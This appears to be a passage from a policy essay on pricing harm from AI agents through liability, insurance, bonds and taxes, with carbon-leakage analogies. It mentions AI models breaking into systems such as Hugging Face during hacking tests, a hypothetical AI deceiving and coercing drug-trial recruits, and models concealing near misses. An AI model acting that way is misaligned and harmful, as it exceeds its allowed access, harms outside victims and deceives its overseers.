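The case for charging developers is strongest for faults in the model itself. Suppose better training would cost $2 million and prevent one cent of harm on each of 500 million tasks, or $5 million in total. If a thousand deployers each ran 500,000 of the tasks and were charged for the harm, each would save $5,000 from the training, so none would pay for it alone. Charging deployers could still give the developer a reason to do the training, because they would pay up to a cent more per task for a safer model. But deployers would have to know which model was safer, and tests of whether agents cheat are a poor guide to how much harm the agents do. Charging the developer removes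 the need for deployers to make that comparison.

It is better to charge deployers when the harm comes from what an agent can access. Suppose a deployer gives an agent permission to change its servers for a job that only requires reading files. The deployer can withhold that permission, whereas a developer who had to pay for the resulting harm could charge more for risky permissions but would have to monitor how thousands of customers set up their agents.

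A user who tells an agent to commit fraud could have prevented the harm without spending anything, by not giving the instruction. But such users are often hard to find or have little money, so charging them alone would leave much of the harm unpriced. Charging the developer or deployer as well gives them a reason to make agents refuse such requests.

Choosing whom to charge is harder when either of two parties could have prevented the harm, as Anthropic thinks was true of its models' break-ins during hacking tests. Suppose a test's operator could prevent $100,000 of expected harm by spending $60,000, and the developer could do so by spending $80,000. If each must pay for half of the harm, neither will act alone, because doing so would save it only $50,000. Both would gain by sharing the operator's $60,000 cost, if they could agree to do so. Charging each the full $100,000 might lead both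 to act, at a total cost of $140,000. The simplest solution is to charge the operator for all of the harm, but a regulator can only do that if it knows whose remedy is cheaper.

### Contracts, subscriptions and premiums

The firm that the law charges may not end up paying. A contract between a developer and a deployer can't stop an outside victim from suing, but it can require one to reimburse the other.

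If the law charges a developer $0.80 a task and deployers agree to reimburse the charge, the developer gains nothing from the $0.10 safeguard that halves the harm. Deployers would gladly pay for the safeguard, but they may not know that it exists or be able to check that it works. Passing on a charge doesn't normally weaken the incentive to install safeguards, because a firm that recovers the charge through a higher market price still keeps what it saves by doing less harm. A contract that refunds the firm's actual charges is an exception, because the refund falls along with the charges.

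Liability caps cause a similar problem. Suppose a deployer pays $1 million to victims and tries to recover it from the developer whose model was at fault. If their contract limits the developer's liability to a year's fees of $20,000, the developer pays for only 2% of the harm.

Contracts can also preserve the incentive. In 2023, Microsoft promised to pay if a copyright holder sued a business customer over output from its Copilot assistant, provided the customer had used the built-in filters. Microsoft took on a risk it could reduce through product design, and customers still had a reason to use the filters.

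Under a flat subscription, users don't pay more when their tasks do more harm. Suppose subscribers pay $20 a month and run an average of 50 tasks each, and a new harm price costs the company 4 cents a task. If the company raises the subscription to $22, it passes on the whole charge, but an extra task still costs the user nothing. Someone who runs 500 tasks does $20 of harm and pays only $2 more, while people who run very few tasks may cancel. The company still pays 4 cents for each task, so it has a reason to add safeguards or limit heavy use. It could also charge extra for the riskiest tasks and leave the rest in the subscription.

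Where insurers are willing to cover AI, insurance can remove a company's own incentive to prevent harm. Suppose a company's agents cause $800,000 of expected damages a year, and its insurer charges a premium of $900,000 based only on the company's revenue. A safeguard that halves the damages saves the insurer $400,000 but saves the company nothing. If the company had to pay the first $50,000 of every $200,000 claim, it would bear a quarter of the damages. Cutting the premium by $400,000 for companies that install the safeguard would restore the full incentive, but the insurer would need to check that the safeguard was in use and estimate how much harm it prevented.

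## Harms larger than the firm can pay for

Suppose a firm worth $5 billion runs a model that has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of harm over the next year. The expected harm is $500 million. But the firm can't lose more than it is worth, so it expects to pay only 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million. The priced share is 10%, even if every victim sues and every court gets the damages right. Pricing that share secures 19% of the gain from full pricing, by the squared rule.

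Higher damages would not help. The multiplier for undetected harms increases what a firm owes, but this firm already stands to lose everything.

Limited liability also affects which risks a firm prefers. A 10% chance of $5 billion of harm and a 1% chance of $50 billion both have an expected harm of $500 million, but the firm would expect to pay the full $500 million only in the first case. It therefore has a reason to replace moderate, fairly likely harms with enormous, unlikely ones. It also has no reason to make a disaster smaller unless the harm falls below $5 billion. A safeguard that cut the damage from $50 billion to $10 billion would lower expected harm by $400 million but save the firm nothing, because either amount would ruin it.

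### Which AI companies could pay

A firm is judgment-proof if it can't pay what a court orders. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurer, asked which AI companies would be judgment-proof if they owed $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Based on figures from mid-2025, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars and could have paid. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge, because they might have had to raise the money from investors just after a disaster. Much of a young AI company's value lies in its staff, who can leave, so victims might collect far less than the company had been worth.

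Trout concludes that a lack of assets is not the AI industry's main problem, and gives more weight to the race for market share and to overconfident founders. Trout doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. That may be right for a $20 billion loss, but some disasters could cost far more. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. A company worth $2 trillion could pay only an eighth of that.

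### Care under strict liability and negligence

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how limited assets affect a firm's care under the two main liability rules. Let *x* be the firm's spending on care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident, *L* the harm and *y* the firm's assets. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. Under strict liability, a firm with assets below *L* minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*, as if the accident would do only *y* of harm. It takes less care the fewer assets it has, and none if it has very few.

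Under negligence, a firm that takes the best level of care owes nothing if an accident happens anyway. Taking that care therefore saves the firm all its expected damages, whereas under strict liability care only makes damages less likely. As a firm's assets grow, its care under negligence jumps to the best level before it can pay for the full harm.

For example, suppose an accident would do $2.5 billion of harm, and spending *x* million dollars on care reduces its chance to 1/(10 + *x*). With no care, the chance is 10%. Society does best if the firm spends $40 million, which lowers the chance to 2%. Like Shavell's analysis, the example leaves out that money spent on care is no longer there to pay damages.

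| Firm's assets | Care under strict liability | Chance of accident | Care under negligence | Chance of accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $0 | 10% | $0 | 10% |
| $400 million | $10 million | 5% | $10 million | 5% |
| $900 million | $20 million | 3.3% | $40 million | 2% |
| $1.6 billion | $30 million | 2.5% | $40 million | 2% |
| $2.5 billion | $40 million | 2% | $40 million | 2% |

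The jump comes when the firm's assets reach $625 million, a quarter of the harm. A careless firm with those assets would do best to spend $15 million on care and expect to pay $25 million in damages, for a total of $40 million. Under a negligence rule, it could avoid damages by spending the same $40 million on care, and a firm with more assets would save money by doing so.

This is an argument against Weil's proposal of strict liability for advanced AI, at least for developers with few assets. But negligence works this well only if courts know how much care is enough. Weil says in the AXRP interview that victims would struggle to name a precaution that would have prevented their injury, since nobody yet knows how to build reliably safe systems. Courts also rarely ask whether the activity was worth doing. After a car hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was speeding but rarely whether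 the trip was necessary. In the example, a careful firm still causes $50 million of expected harm that it never pays for, so it may continue a project that isn't worth the risk.

### Charging for expected harm before release

A firm worth $5 billion can't pay for $50 billion of harm, but it can pay $500 million in advance for a 1% chance of it. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) compares charges made before and after harm occurs in a model of a single AI developer.

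The developer decides how innovative to make its system. More innovative systems are more useful, but their side effects are less certain. The developer can test the system on a small group before deciding whether to release it to everyone. It charges users the full amount *v* that a licence is worth to them. Each licence does an expected harm *e* to each of *N* households and to the developer. The developer counts only its own share of the harm, so it releases the system if *v* is at least *e*. Society gains only if *v* is at least (*N* + 1)*e*. The developer's priced share is therefore 1/(*N* + 1).

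With 999 households and a licence worth $50, society loses if each licence does more than 5 cents of harm per person, but the developer releases the system unless the harm exceeds $50 per person. The developer also tests too little. When the side effects are moderately uncertain, it releases the system to everyone at once, although testing it first would be better for society.

If the developer can always pay, charging it afterwards for the harm it did to others corrects all these decisions. Guerreiro and colleagues then assume that the charge can't exceed the developer's revenue. Suppose selling a $50 licence has a 1% chance of causing $10,000 of harm to outsiders. The expected harm is $100, so the developer shouldn't sell it. But the developer can be charged at most $50, so it expects to pay 50 cents and sells the licence.

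A $100 charge before the sale would take all the revenue, so the developer would have no reason to sell. If the chance of harm were 0.3%, the charge would be $30, and the developer would pay it and keep $20. Limited liability no longer matters, because any system worth releasing brings in enough to cover its expected harm. This holds only if the developer collects everything the system is worth to its users. A developer that gives its model away has no revenue to pay the charge with, however useful the model is.

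### Disagreement about the risk

Guerreiro and colleagues nevertheless call such taxes "unworkable" for AI, mainly because developers and regulators disagree about the risk. Optimistic developers underestimate their own share of the harm, so the ideal tax would be slightly higher for optimists and slightly lower for pessimists, which would give developers a reason to pretend to be pessimists. Optimists also expect the test to reassure the regulator and so reduce their tax, which encourages them to design riskier systems than the regulator would like. The tax would also be hard to enforce because developers would have to pay large sums in advance for harm that may never happen.

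"Unworkable" seems too strong. The tax is already based on the regulator's estimate of the harm to everyone else. The adjustment for optimism concerns only the harm to the developer, which is a thousandth of the total with 999 households, so a regulator could ignore it. The effect on design is a more serious problem.

Optimism about risk weakens a charge imposed after the event much more. A developer that estimates the risk at a tenth of its true level expects to pay a tenth of the true amount, even if it can afford to pay in full. Guerreiro and colleagues' version of that charge corrects only for the developer's own share, so it would not be enough to offset this optimism.

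### Testing and approval

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that regulators require tests and approve a system only if its expected benefits exceed its expected harm, as they do for medicines. A developer can't avoid this rule by having too few assets to pay for the harm. The regulator still has to estimate the harm, but only well enough to tell whether it is larger than the benefit.

The developer doesn't pay for the harm that an approved system does. Suppose it can build a system worth $100 million that does $10 million of expected harm, or one worth $120 million that does $60 million. Both cost the same to develop, and the regulator would approve either. The developer builds the second because it earns $20 million more, which leaves society $30 million worse off than the first would. If the regulator threatens to reject everything except the first design, the developer has little reason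 to believe the threat, because rejecting the second system once it has been built would mean giving up a net benefit of $60 million.

In the model, a test does almost no harm because almost nobody takes part. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a rule that first applied just before release would have come too late.

### Damages for near misses

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes making firms pay for potential disasters while they still have the money. If an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court would order compensation for that harm and add punitive damages for the risk of catastrophe.

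The firm worth $5 billion leaves $450 million of its expected harm unpaid each year. Suppose it also has a 10% chance each year of a near miss that reveals the danger. Punitive damages of $4.5 billion per near miss, which the firm could just about afford, would add $450 million a year to its expected payments and bring the priced share to 100%. If the chance of a near miss were only 5%, the damages would have to be $9 billion, and the firm would be judgment-proof again.

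Weil gives the example of an AI system that recruits people for a risky drug trial by deceiving and coercing them. Each of the 100 participants suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That is an expected harm of $2 billion, which is divided among the participants, so each receives another $20 million. These extra awards cover the whole risk only if such a near miss was certain to happen. If its chance was one in ten, they would have to total $20 billion, for the same reason that damages must rise when only one harm in ten leads to liability.

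The proposal's main advantage is that a jury estimates the risk after seeing how the system failed, whereas a tax office has to estimate it beforehand. Weil admits that the estimate would still be very hard to make. But regulators who write safety rules need a similar estimate, and they also need to know which safeguards work. Liability leaves developers to work out the safeguards and gives them a reason to invent better ones or delay a release until they have them. Juries' errors would matter little if overestimates and underestimates roughly cancelled out. After a breach like the one at Hugging Face, a court could charge for the harm the same lapse might have done at a hospital, even if the actual loss was small.

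American law would have to change first. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to award many times the victims' losses. In the drug trial, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change.

### Preventing near misses but not disasters

Critics worry that firms would prevent near misses without preventing disasters. A developer might train its model to avoid small, visible failures, or keep the model away from work where failures tend to come to light. If the firm in the example halved its chance of a near miss this way, it would save $225 million a year while a disaster remained just as likely. Courts could double the damages for each near miss to offset this, but the firm couldn't pay the doubled amount.

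Weil shares this worry and proposes awarding the largest damages where preventing the near miss would also have made a catastrophe less likely. A firm whose system deceived trial participants would owe large damages, because training the system not to deceive people should reduce the risk of both the near miss and a catastrophe. The firm would owe little for a failure that a simple filter could have stopped.

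This would weaken the incentive to hide near misses but probably not remove it. Juries would have to work out how a firm would have prevented the failure, and the firm may know of ways to hide it that never come up in court. Weil also accepts that governments would need other policies if disasters are likely to come without warning. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 suggest that near misses are fairly common now, but more capable models may be better at concealing what they do.

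### What insurers covered in 2026

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models. A developer that dismissed the risk would then have to persuade a more cautious insurer. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that insurance probably won't work without liability.

Many insurers tried to avoid AI risks in 2026. Verisk, whose subsidiary ISO writes standard wording for American policies, offers three exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance, which covers businesses against claims for injury and property damage. The broadest also excludes "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. A lawyer quoted by Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, has seen more and more insurers apply to state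 regulators to use these exclusions. AI exclusions are also spreading in professional liability insurance, according to Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over what the new wording covers.

Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their policies instead of excluding AI, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Some are discussing exclusions for cases where one model causes losses at many companies at once. A policy that covers break-ins may not apply when an agent does damage with access its owner deliberately gave it. Even when a policy applies, the largest part of a cyber claim is usually the policyholder's own lost business, which is not an external harm.

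According to a report described by Rosanes (2026) in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, most insurers don't mention AI in their policies, which could lead to disputed claims. Courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favour, but Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure. Most catastrophic harm from AI is therefore uninsured.

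When an insurer excludes AI harm from a policy, a company that can afford to pay its victims has more reason to be careful, because it now bears the full cost itself. A company with few assets will leave its victims unpaid. A company that doesn't know it has lost its cover won't change anything, and such companies may be common. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally says insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it. Her company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, so she has a commercial interest in the problem.

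### Whether premiums reflect conduct

There is little sign so far that insurers can match premiums to how carefully a company uses AI, and they have few past claims to learn from. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that merely deploy AI barely appear. Kenneally says standard cybersecurity measures would not have helped in 92% of AI incidents. If so, discounts for those measures would mostly reward the wrong safeguards.

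Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL sell policies specifically for AI, covering risks such as false outputs and poor performance. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to monitor every agent a customer runs, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Such monitoring could let insurers base premiums on how agents behave. But Harbor has raised only $10 million, so it would need backing from larger insurers to cover a serious loss.

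### Compulsory insurance and bonds

Firms with few assets have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's example, someone who owns $30,000 and might owe $100,000 would spend seven-tenths of the premium to cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Governments could require insurance, but Shavell shows that this can make firms less careful. A fully insured firm takes the best level of care if insurers can observe its care and set premiums accordingly, but takes none if they can't. In the earlier example, the chance of an accident would then return to 10%, twice the chance for an uninsured firm with $400 million.

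Weil would avoid this by starting the insurance only after the firm has lost its own assets. The firm worth $5 billion could buy another $20 billion of cover. If the premium varied with the firm's risk, the priced share would rise from 10% to 50%. With a flat premium it would stay at 10%, because the firm would still have its own $5 billion at stake.

Trout thinks a law requiring insurance for every AI risk would do less good than one limited to catastrophes, where competition and reputation give firms too little reason to be careful. In Trout's view, the best insurer would be a specialist owned jointly by the main developers, which could afford to study their safety in detail. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it owned outright, since that would only move the risk within one company.

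Another option is to require a bond, money that the firm sets aside and loses if it does harm. Minimum asset requirements, which Shavell (2005) compares with compulsory insurance, work in a similar way. Nobody has to monitor how careful the firm is, because its own money is at risk. But a bond large enough for the worst case would exclude firms that could easily pay for the expected harm. If tying up money costs 2 cents per dollar a year, a $50 billion bond would cost $1 billion a year to cover $500 million of expected harm.

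### Nuclear power and the state as last insurer

The American nuclear industry has combined private insurance with a state guarantee since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes three layers of coverage: private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage, nuclear companies jointly cover about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. The paper proposes a similar structure for AI catastrophes. Trout reports that nuclear insurers vary their premiums with each site's safety rating, so the first layer gives operators a financial reason to take care.

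The next table shows these remedies applied to the firm with a 1% chance of doing $50 billion of harm, assuming that premiums follow risk and that five equal developers share the second nuclear layer.

| Remedy | Priced share | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | The firm can lose only $5 billion |
| $20 billion of insurance above the firm's assets | 50% | Insurers must be able to observe care |
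| $50 billion bond | 100% | Very few firms could provide one |
| Nuclear-style layers, free state guarantee | 6% | The firm pays for little of the worst harm |
| Nuclear-style layers, state charges for the risk | 79% | The state must estimate the risk |

The free guarantee gives the firm a weaker incentive than no scheme at all. The firm pays for the first $500 million through its premium and for $2.6 billion as its share of the second layer, and the law protects the rest of its assets. Victims do much better because they receive full compensation. The other four developers also have a reason to watch the firm, since they would share the cost. Oxford Law Blogs describes a proposal that relies on this effect by making AI companies jointly liable for whatever one of them can't pay.

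Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI because the model creates weak incentives. Regulators know how to make reactors safe, so it matters less that operators don't pay for the worst accidents. Regulators have no equivalent rules for advanced AI. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) adds that insurers and victims may disagree about what counts as an AI incident. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), which also follows the nuclear precedent, proposes compulsory insurance that would cover events that could easily have become catastrophes, so developers would pay for some near misses too.

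The government could strengthen the incentive by charging for its guarantee. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes compulsory fees based on each developer's risk, which the government would estimate by surveying experts, including the developers themselves. To encourage honesty, it would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that rewards answers that are more common than the respondents predicted. The fee is a tax on expected harm, so a developer would pay it before any disaster could bankrupt the firm. But honest experts can still disagree. If their estimates of the chance of a $50 billion disaster ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the right fee could be anything from $50 million to $5 billion, the full value of the firm in the example.

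## When the activity moves to where it is not priced

A firm can avoid a charge for the harm its agents cause by moving their work to a country without one, or it may lose the work to a competitor there. Either way, some of the harm continues elsewhere. Economists call this leakage and measure it as the rise in harm outside the priced area divided by the fall inside it. If a charge reduces harm at home by $100,000 but increases it abroad by $14,000, leakage is 14% and the net reduction is $86,000.

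### A lower price to allow for leakage

Suppose a charge leads the firm in the running example to give up some tasks, and half of them move abroad, where each does the same $0.80 of harm. Giving up a task then prevents only $0.40 of harm on average, so society gains only if the task was worth less than $0.40. The best price for a government acting alone is therefore *h*(1 − *L*), where *h* is the harm of a task and *L* is leakage.

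| Leakage | Best price per task | Monthly gain at the best price | Monthly gain at $0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.80 | $320,000 | $320,000 |
| 3% | $0.78 | $301,000 | $301,000 |
| 14% | $0.69 | $237,000 | $230,000 |
| 27% | $0.58 | $171,000 | $147,000 |
| 50% | $0.40 | $80,000 | $0 |
| 90% | $0.08 | $3,200 | −$256,000 |

A regulator who ignores 14% leakage and charges the full $0.80 still gets 97% of the available gain. If leakage is 50%, charging the full price achieves nothing, and at 90% it is far worse than charging no price.

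The formula counts harm to everyone. A government that cared only about its own residents could ignore the smoke from a factory that moved overseas, but not AI agents that moved there, because they could still break into computers at home.

Leakage is lower when firms respond to a charge by adding safeguards rather than giving up tasks. Suppose a charge cuts harm by $100,000, of which $80,000 comes from safeguards and $20,000 from tasks the firm gives up. If half of those tasks move abroad, $10,000 of harm moves with them, so leakage is 10%. It would be 50% if the entire cut had come from giving up tasks.

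### Leakage above 100% and below zero

Leakage can exceed 100% if the activity does much more harm in its new location. If 60% of the tasks a firm gives up go to providers whose agents do twice as much harm, leakage is 120% and the charge increases total harm.

Carbon prices can also raise emissions elsewhere through the fuel market. When power companies in one region burn less coal, coal becomes cheaper for other buyers. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) cites a model of American electricity with leakage of 42%. The modellers warned that higher coal exports and gas production could push the total above 100%. A charge that reduced one country's demand for AI chips might similarly make chips cheaper in other countries.

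Leakage can also be negative, which means that harm also decreases outside the priced area. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) models a company with plants in Europe and elsewhere that faces a carbon price only in Europe. Its foreign emissions rise if it can easily replace European production with foreign production. They fall if the higher cost drives away customers faster than the company can shift production.

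Cleaner technology can also spread through the company, depending on how high the price is. At a low price, the company in the model doesn't find new technology worth buying and moves a little production abroad. At a higher price, it invests in the technology and uses it everywhere, which cuts foreign emissions. At a very high price, it makes so little in Europe that the investment no longer pays, and leakage returns. A low price may therefore cause more leakage than a moderate one.

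An AI developer that trained a safer model because of one country's charge would probably sell that model everywhere, since maintaining separate versions is expensive. The charge could therefore also reduce harm from model faults in other countries, an effect called negative leakage. This is less likely when the harm depends on safeguards that each deployer sets up, such as limits on what an agent can access.

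### What models predict and what researchers have observed

Chen and colleagues reviewed 64 studies of leakage from emissions trading. Some used economic models to predict leakage, and the others looked for it afterwards in data on trade, emissions or investment.

The 25 modelling studies with comparable results gave leakage rates from −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. Models of the whole economy gave rates about 17 percentage points lower than narrower models. Covering another 10% of the world's emissions lowered leakage by almost 5 points, and measures against leakage, such as border charges, lowered it by about 9 points. In one model, leakage from lost competitiveness fell from 28% to 3% when China joined the EU's efforts.

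Studies of what happened afterwards found much less leakage through trade. On average, emissions trading had no statistically significant effect on international trade or on how much companies emitted at their plants outside the scheme. But it led them to invest more in places without a carbon price.

Models and studies of past data measure different things, so the studies don't simply refute the models. Models can estimate total leakage across the whole economy, but they often assume that capital can't move, which rules out leakage through investment. Studies of past data usually examine one route of leakage at a time and can't estimate the total. They may also fail to separate the effects of the carbon price from those of a recession or a change in energy prices.

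The two methods give the most similar results for electricity traded between American states. In one model, leakage from California's scheme was 45%. Researchers found that power plants in neighbouring states generated more electricity, much of it from gas, after north-eastern states began charging their own plants for carbon. Electricity may be the best comparison for AI tasks, because it also crosses borders by cable and buyers hardly notice where it came from.

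*How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, 2025) estimated leakage for 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020. The median was about 3%, but the mean was 14%. A few very high rates can produce such a gap, and the high rates in the study came from small open economies and from industries with high emissions, such as basic metals. Neither average describes steelmaking in a small country, so a regulator should look for the rate in its own industry and country.

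### Companies that could move, and companies that did

Multinational companies should find it easiest to move emissions because they already have plants abroad. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues compared 261 multinationals under the EU ETS with 861 others from 2007 to 2014, using emissions the companies reported by region. They found no shift of emissions out of Europe, even among the companies most exposed to foreign competition, and could rule out leakage above 14%. The regulated companies also cut their emissions outside Europe. But the study measured only shifts within companies, so it would have missed any sales European companies lost to foreign rivals.

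Bartram, Hou and Kim (2022), in *Real effects of climate policy*, compared plants before and after California introduced emissions trading. Companies that were short of money moved production and emissions to other states, where they had similar plants with spare capacity, while companies with easier access to finance did not. Moving to another state is easier than moving abroad because there are no tariffs and the language and much of the law are the same.

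Evidence on investment is mixed. D'Arcangelo and Galeotti (2025), in *Environmental policy and investment location*, found that energy-intensive firms were more likely to invest outside the EU ETS. But a study of German multinationals, reported in Clean Energy Wire's *Little evidence of investment leakage due to EU emissions trade*, found no such effect for the vast majority. The effect was particularly small in energy-intensive industries, probably because their plants are expensive to move. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues note that the German companies that did invest abroad had less capital tied up in plants. A company that runs its agents on rented computers has even less capital tied up in one place.

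### How much low prices and free allowances explain

Most studies of the EU ETS cover years when carbon was cheap and governments gave exposed industries many free allowances. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues conclude only that "modest differences in carbon prices" don't cause leakage.

Free allowances reduce a company's incentive to move if it receives them in proportion to its output. The steel maker in the earlier example would save only €25 per tonne of steel, rather than €100, by moving to a country without a carbon price. If it stays, that shows only that a saving of €25 per tonne is too small to make it move.

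Free allowances may also have slowed cuts at home. Industrial emissions in the EU ETS fell by less than 9% from 2013 to 2022, compared with nearly 30% in the energy sector, which got far fewer free allowances, according to the Brussels think tank Bruegel. Part of the gap probably comes from power companies having cheaper ways to cut emissions.

But low prices don't guarantee low leakage. China's pilot schemes charged about $5 a tonne on average, yet within about three years firms were investing more in places outside the schemes, and some were shifting emissions to sister companies there. In the models Chen and colleagues reviewed, higher carbon prices were not associated with more leakage. How easily firms could move seems to have mattered more than the price, at least within the range of prices researchers have studied.

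### The EU's carbon border charge

The EU is gradually replacing free allowances with the carbon border adjustment mechanism, a charge on the carbon emitted in producing imported steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. Importers must buy a certificate for each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted. They can deduct an amount that reflects the free allowances EU producers still get and any carbon price already paid abroad.

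Suppose making a tonne of imported steel emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and an EU producer would get free allowances for 1.5 tonnes. At €75 a certificate, roughly the price in EUROMETAL's *European Commission announces Q2 2026 CBAM certificate price*, the importer owes €37.50. If the steel maker has already paid €10 in its own country, the importer owes €27.50. Once the deduction for free allowances disappears in 2034, the importer will owe €140 on the same figures.

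In theory, such a charge allows a higher price at home. In the model of American cement makers described earlier, taxing the carbon in imports raised the best tax on coastal plants from $5 to $25 a ton.

Importers owe the EU's carbon charge on goods brought in since January 2026, but have not paid anything yet. Certificates go on sale on 1 February 2027, and importers must surrender the first by 30 September that year, as Silva (2026) explains in *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*. The first year can therefore show how companies prepared for the charge, but not how well the EU collects it.

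EU imports of flat and long steel fell 17.6% year on year in the first nine months of 2026 (Silva, 2026, *EU's flats and longs imports fall in January-September 2026*). The carbon charge may have contributed, but imports of flat steel from China rose 71%, even though Chinese exporters can expect only small deductions for carbon prices paid at home. The EU also limits steel imports through quotas, which matter more to importers' decisions than the carbon charge, according to Argus Media's *EU Steel Imports*. Lower imports don't prove that leakage has fallen, because leakage depends on emissions outside the EU.

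Data on individual companies are more informative. Vriz, Taschini and colleagues (2026, *Nature Climate Change*) matched Indian steel companies' shipments with estimates of their emissions. While EU importers had to report emissions but did not yet have to pay for them, companies with high emissions cut their exports to the EU, and companies with low emissions did not.

This could mean that Indian steel is getting cleaner, or that companies with high emissions are selling to other countries instead. China could redirect its exports in this way on a large scale. In *A guide to the EU CBAM*, a report for the campaign group Sandbag, Neder (2026) calculates that the exports covered by the charge make up only 0.8% of China's flat steel production. If China sent its cleanest products to Europe, its annual bill in 2034 would fall from about €1.4 billion to €300 million, even if its total emissions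 did not fall.

Exporters can also avoid the charge by turning steel into a product it doesn't cover before shipping it. On 1 December 2026, EU negotiators agreed that from 2028 the charge would also cover 417 products made largely of steel, iron or aluminium, according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026). The deal still needs formal approval and would allow temporary exemptions in emergencies.

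The deduction for carbon prices paid abroad may also reduce leakage by giving other governments a reason to charge for carbon and keep the money. Haas (2026) reports in *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* that the EU's new deduction rules recognise Turkey's emissions trading system. Turkey is the EU's largest foreign supplier of flat steel.

### Routes around a charge on AI agents

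A company that wants to avoid a charge on AI agents has at least three options.

| Route | Charges it could avoid | Charges that could still reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Buy from a foreign provider | Charges on domestic developers | A charge on the customer for using agents, or for harm they do |
| Download a model and run it in-house | Taxes on tokens sold, charges on closed models | A charge on the deployer for harm, or on computing |
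| Build an agent from parts the law doesn't count as one | Charges on products sold as agents | A charge for harm, however the company built the agent |

The third route resembles turning steel into a product that the border charge doesn't cover. A developer could sell an ordinary chatbot, and a customer could add the software that lets it browse and run code. A charge on agents sold would not apply to the resulting agent, although it could do just as much harm as one sold complete.

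The second route depends on how good the downloadable models are. Suppose the best of them is three months behind the best closed models at most tasks and six months behind at hacking.

A model three months behind is probably good enough for most office work, so a modest charge on closed models could lead many customers to switch to open ones. The most demanding hacking tasks would be harder to move, but six months is a short delay, and a downloaded model stays available whatever the law later requires.

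Suppose every customer in the running example values a task done by a closed model $0.30 more than the same task done by a downloaded one, after accounting for running costs. Both kinds of model do $0.80 of harm a task, but only closed models face the charge. With a charge of $0.29 a task, nobody switches, and society gains $190,000 a month. If the charge rises to $0.80, all customers switch to downloaded models and run 1.7 million tasks a month on a model that is worse for them. The government then collects nothing, and society is $315,000 a month worse off than with no charge.

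Real customers differ, so they would switch more gradually than in the example, but a leakage rate that is low at a small charge may still climb as the charge rises. The highest workable charge on closed models falls as downloadable ones catch up. Downloaded models may also do more harm per task, because their developers can't monitor them and users can remove their safeguards.

### Charging where people use agents, or where the harm lands

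AI will probably leak more than cement or steel. Cement is heavy and expensive to transport, and a steelworks can take years to build, but a business can change AI providers by editing some software and can rent computers in another country the same day. If AI tasks leaked at 45%, the rate suggested by the model of California's electricity, the best price in the running example would be $0.44.

Opponents of this view argue that AI activity will move to places where its harm isn't priced only if governments charge the wrong company. A government could charge businesses for the harm their agents do, whichever model they use and wherever it runs. An American retailer then couldn't avoid the charge by switching to a Chinese model. The EU already does something similar with value-added tax, which it requires foreign companies to charge when they sell digital services to EU consumers.

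Liability can reach further if it applies wherever the harm occurs. A hospital in California can sue over a break-in there even if the agent ran in Singapore. Liability would also cover harm from tests of unreleased models, which have no customers to charge.

Both approaches depend on finding the responsible party and making it pay. Suppose a government charges deployers 80 cents a task for harm from any model. It traces 60% of the harm from closed models, whose developers keep records, but only 10% of the harm from downloaded ones. The expected charge is then 48 cents a task for a closed model and 8 cents for a downloaded one. Customers still switch to the downloaded model, because the 40-cent difference is more than the 30 cents extra they would pay for the closed one.

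A government could narrow the difference by presuming against deployers that keep no logs. It could also get records from cloud companies, because the largest models need more computing power than most businesses own. The EU's border charge lets importers use standard emission figures when they lack a producer's own data, and a regulator could similarly assume a standard level of harm for models without reliable test results. That level would have to be high enough that developers gained nothing by withholding their results.

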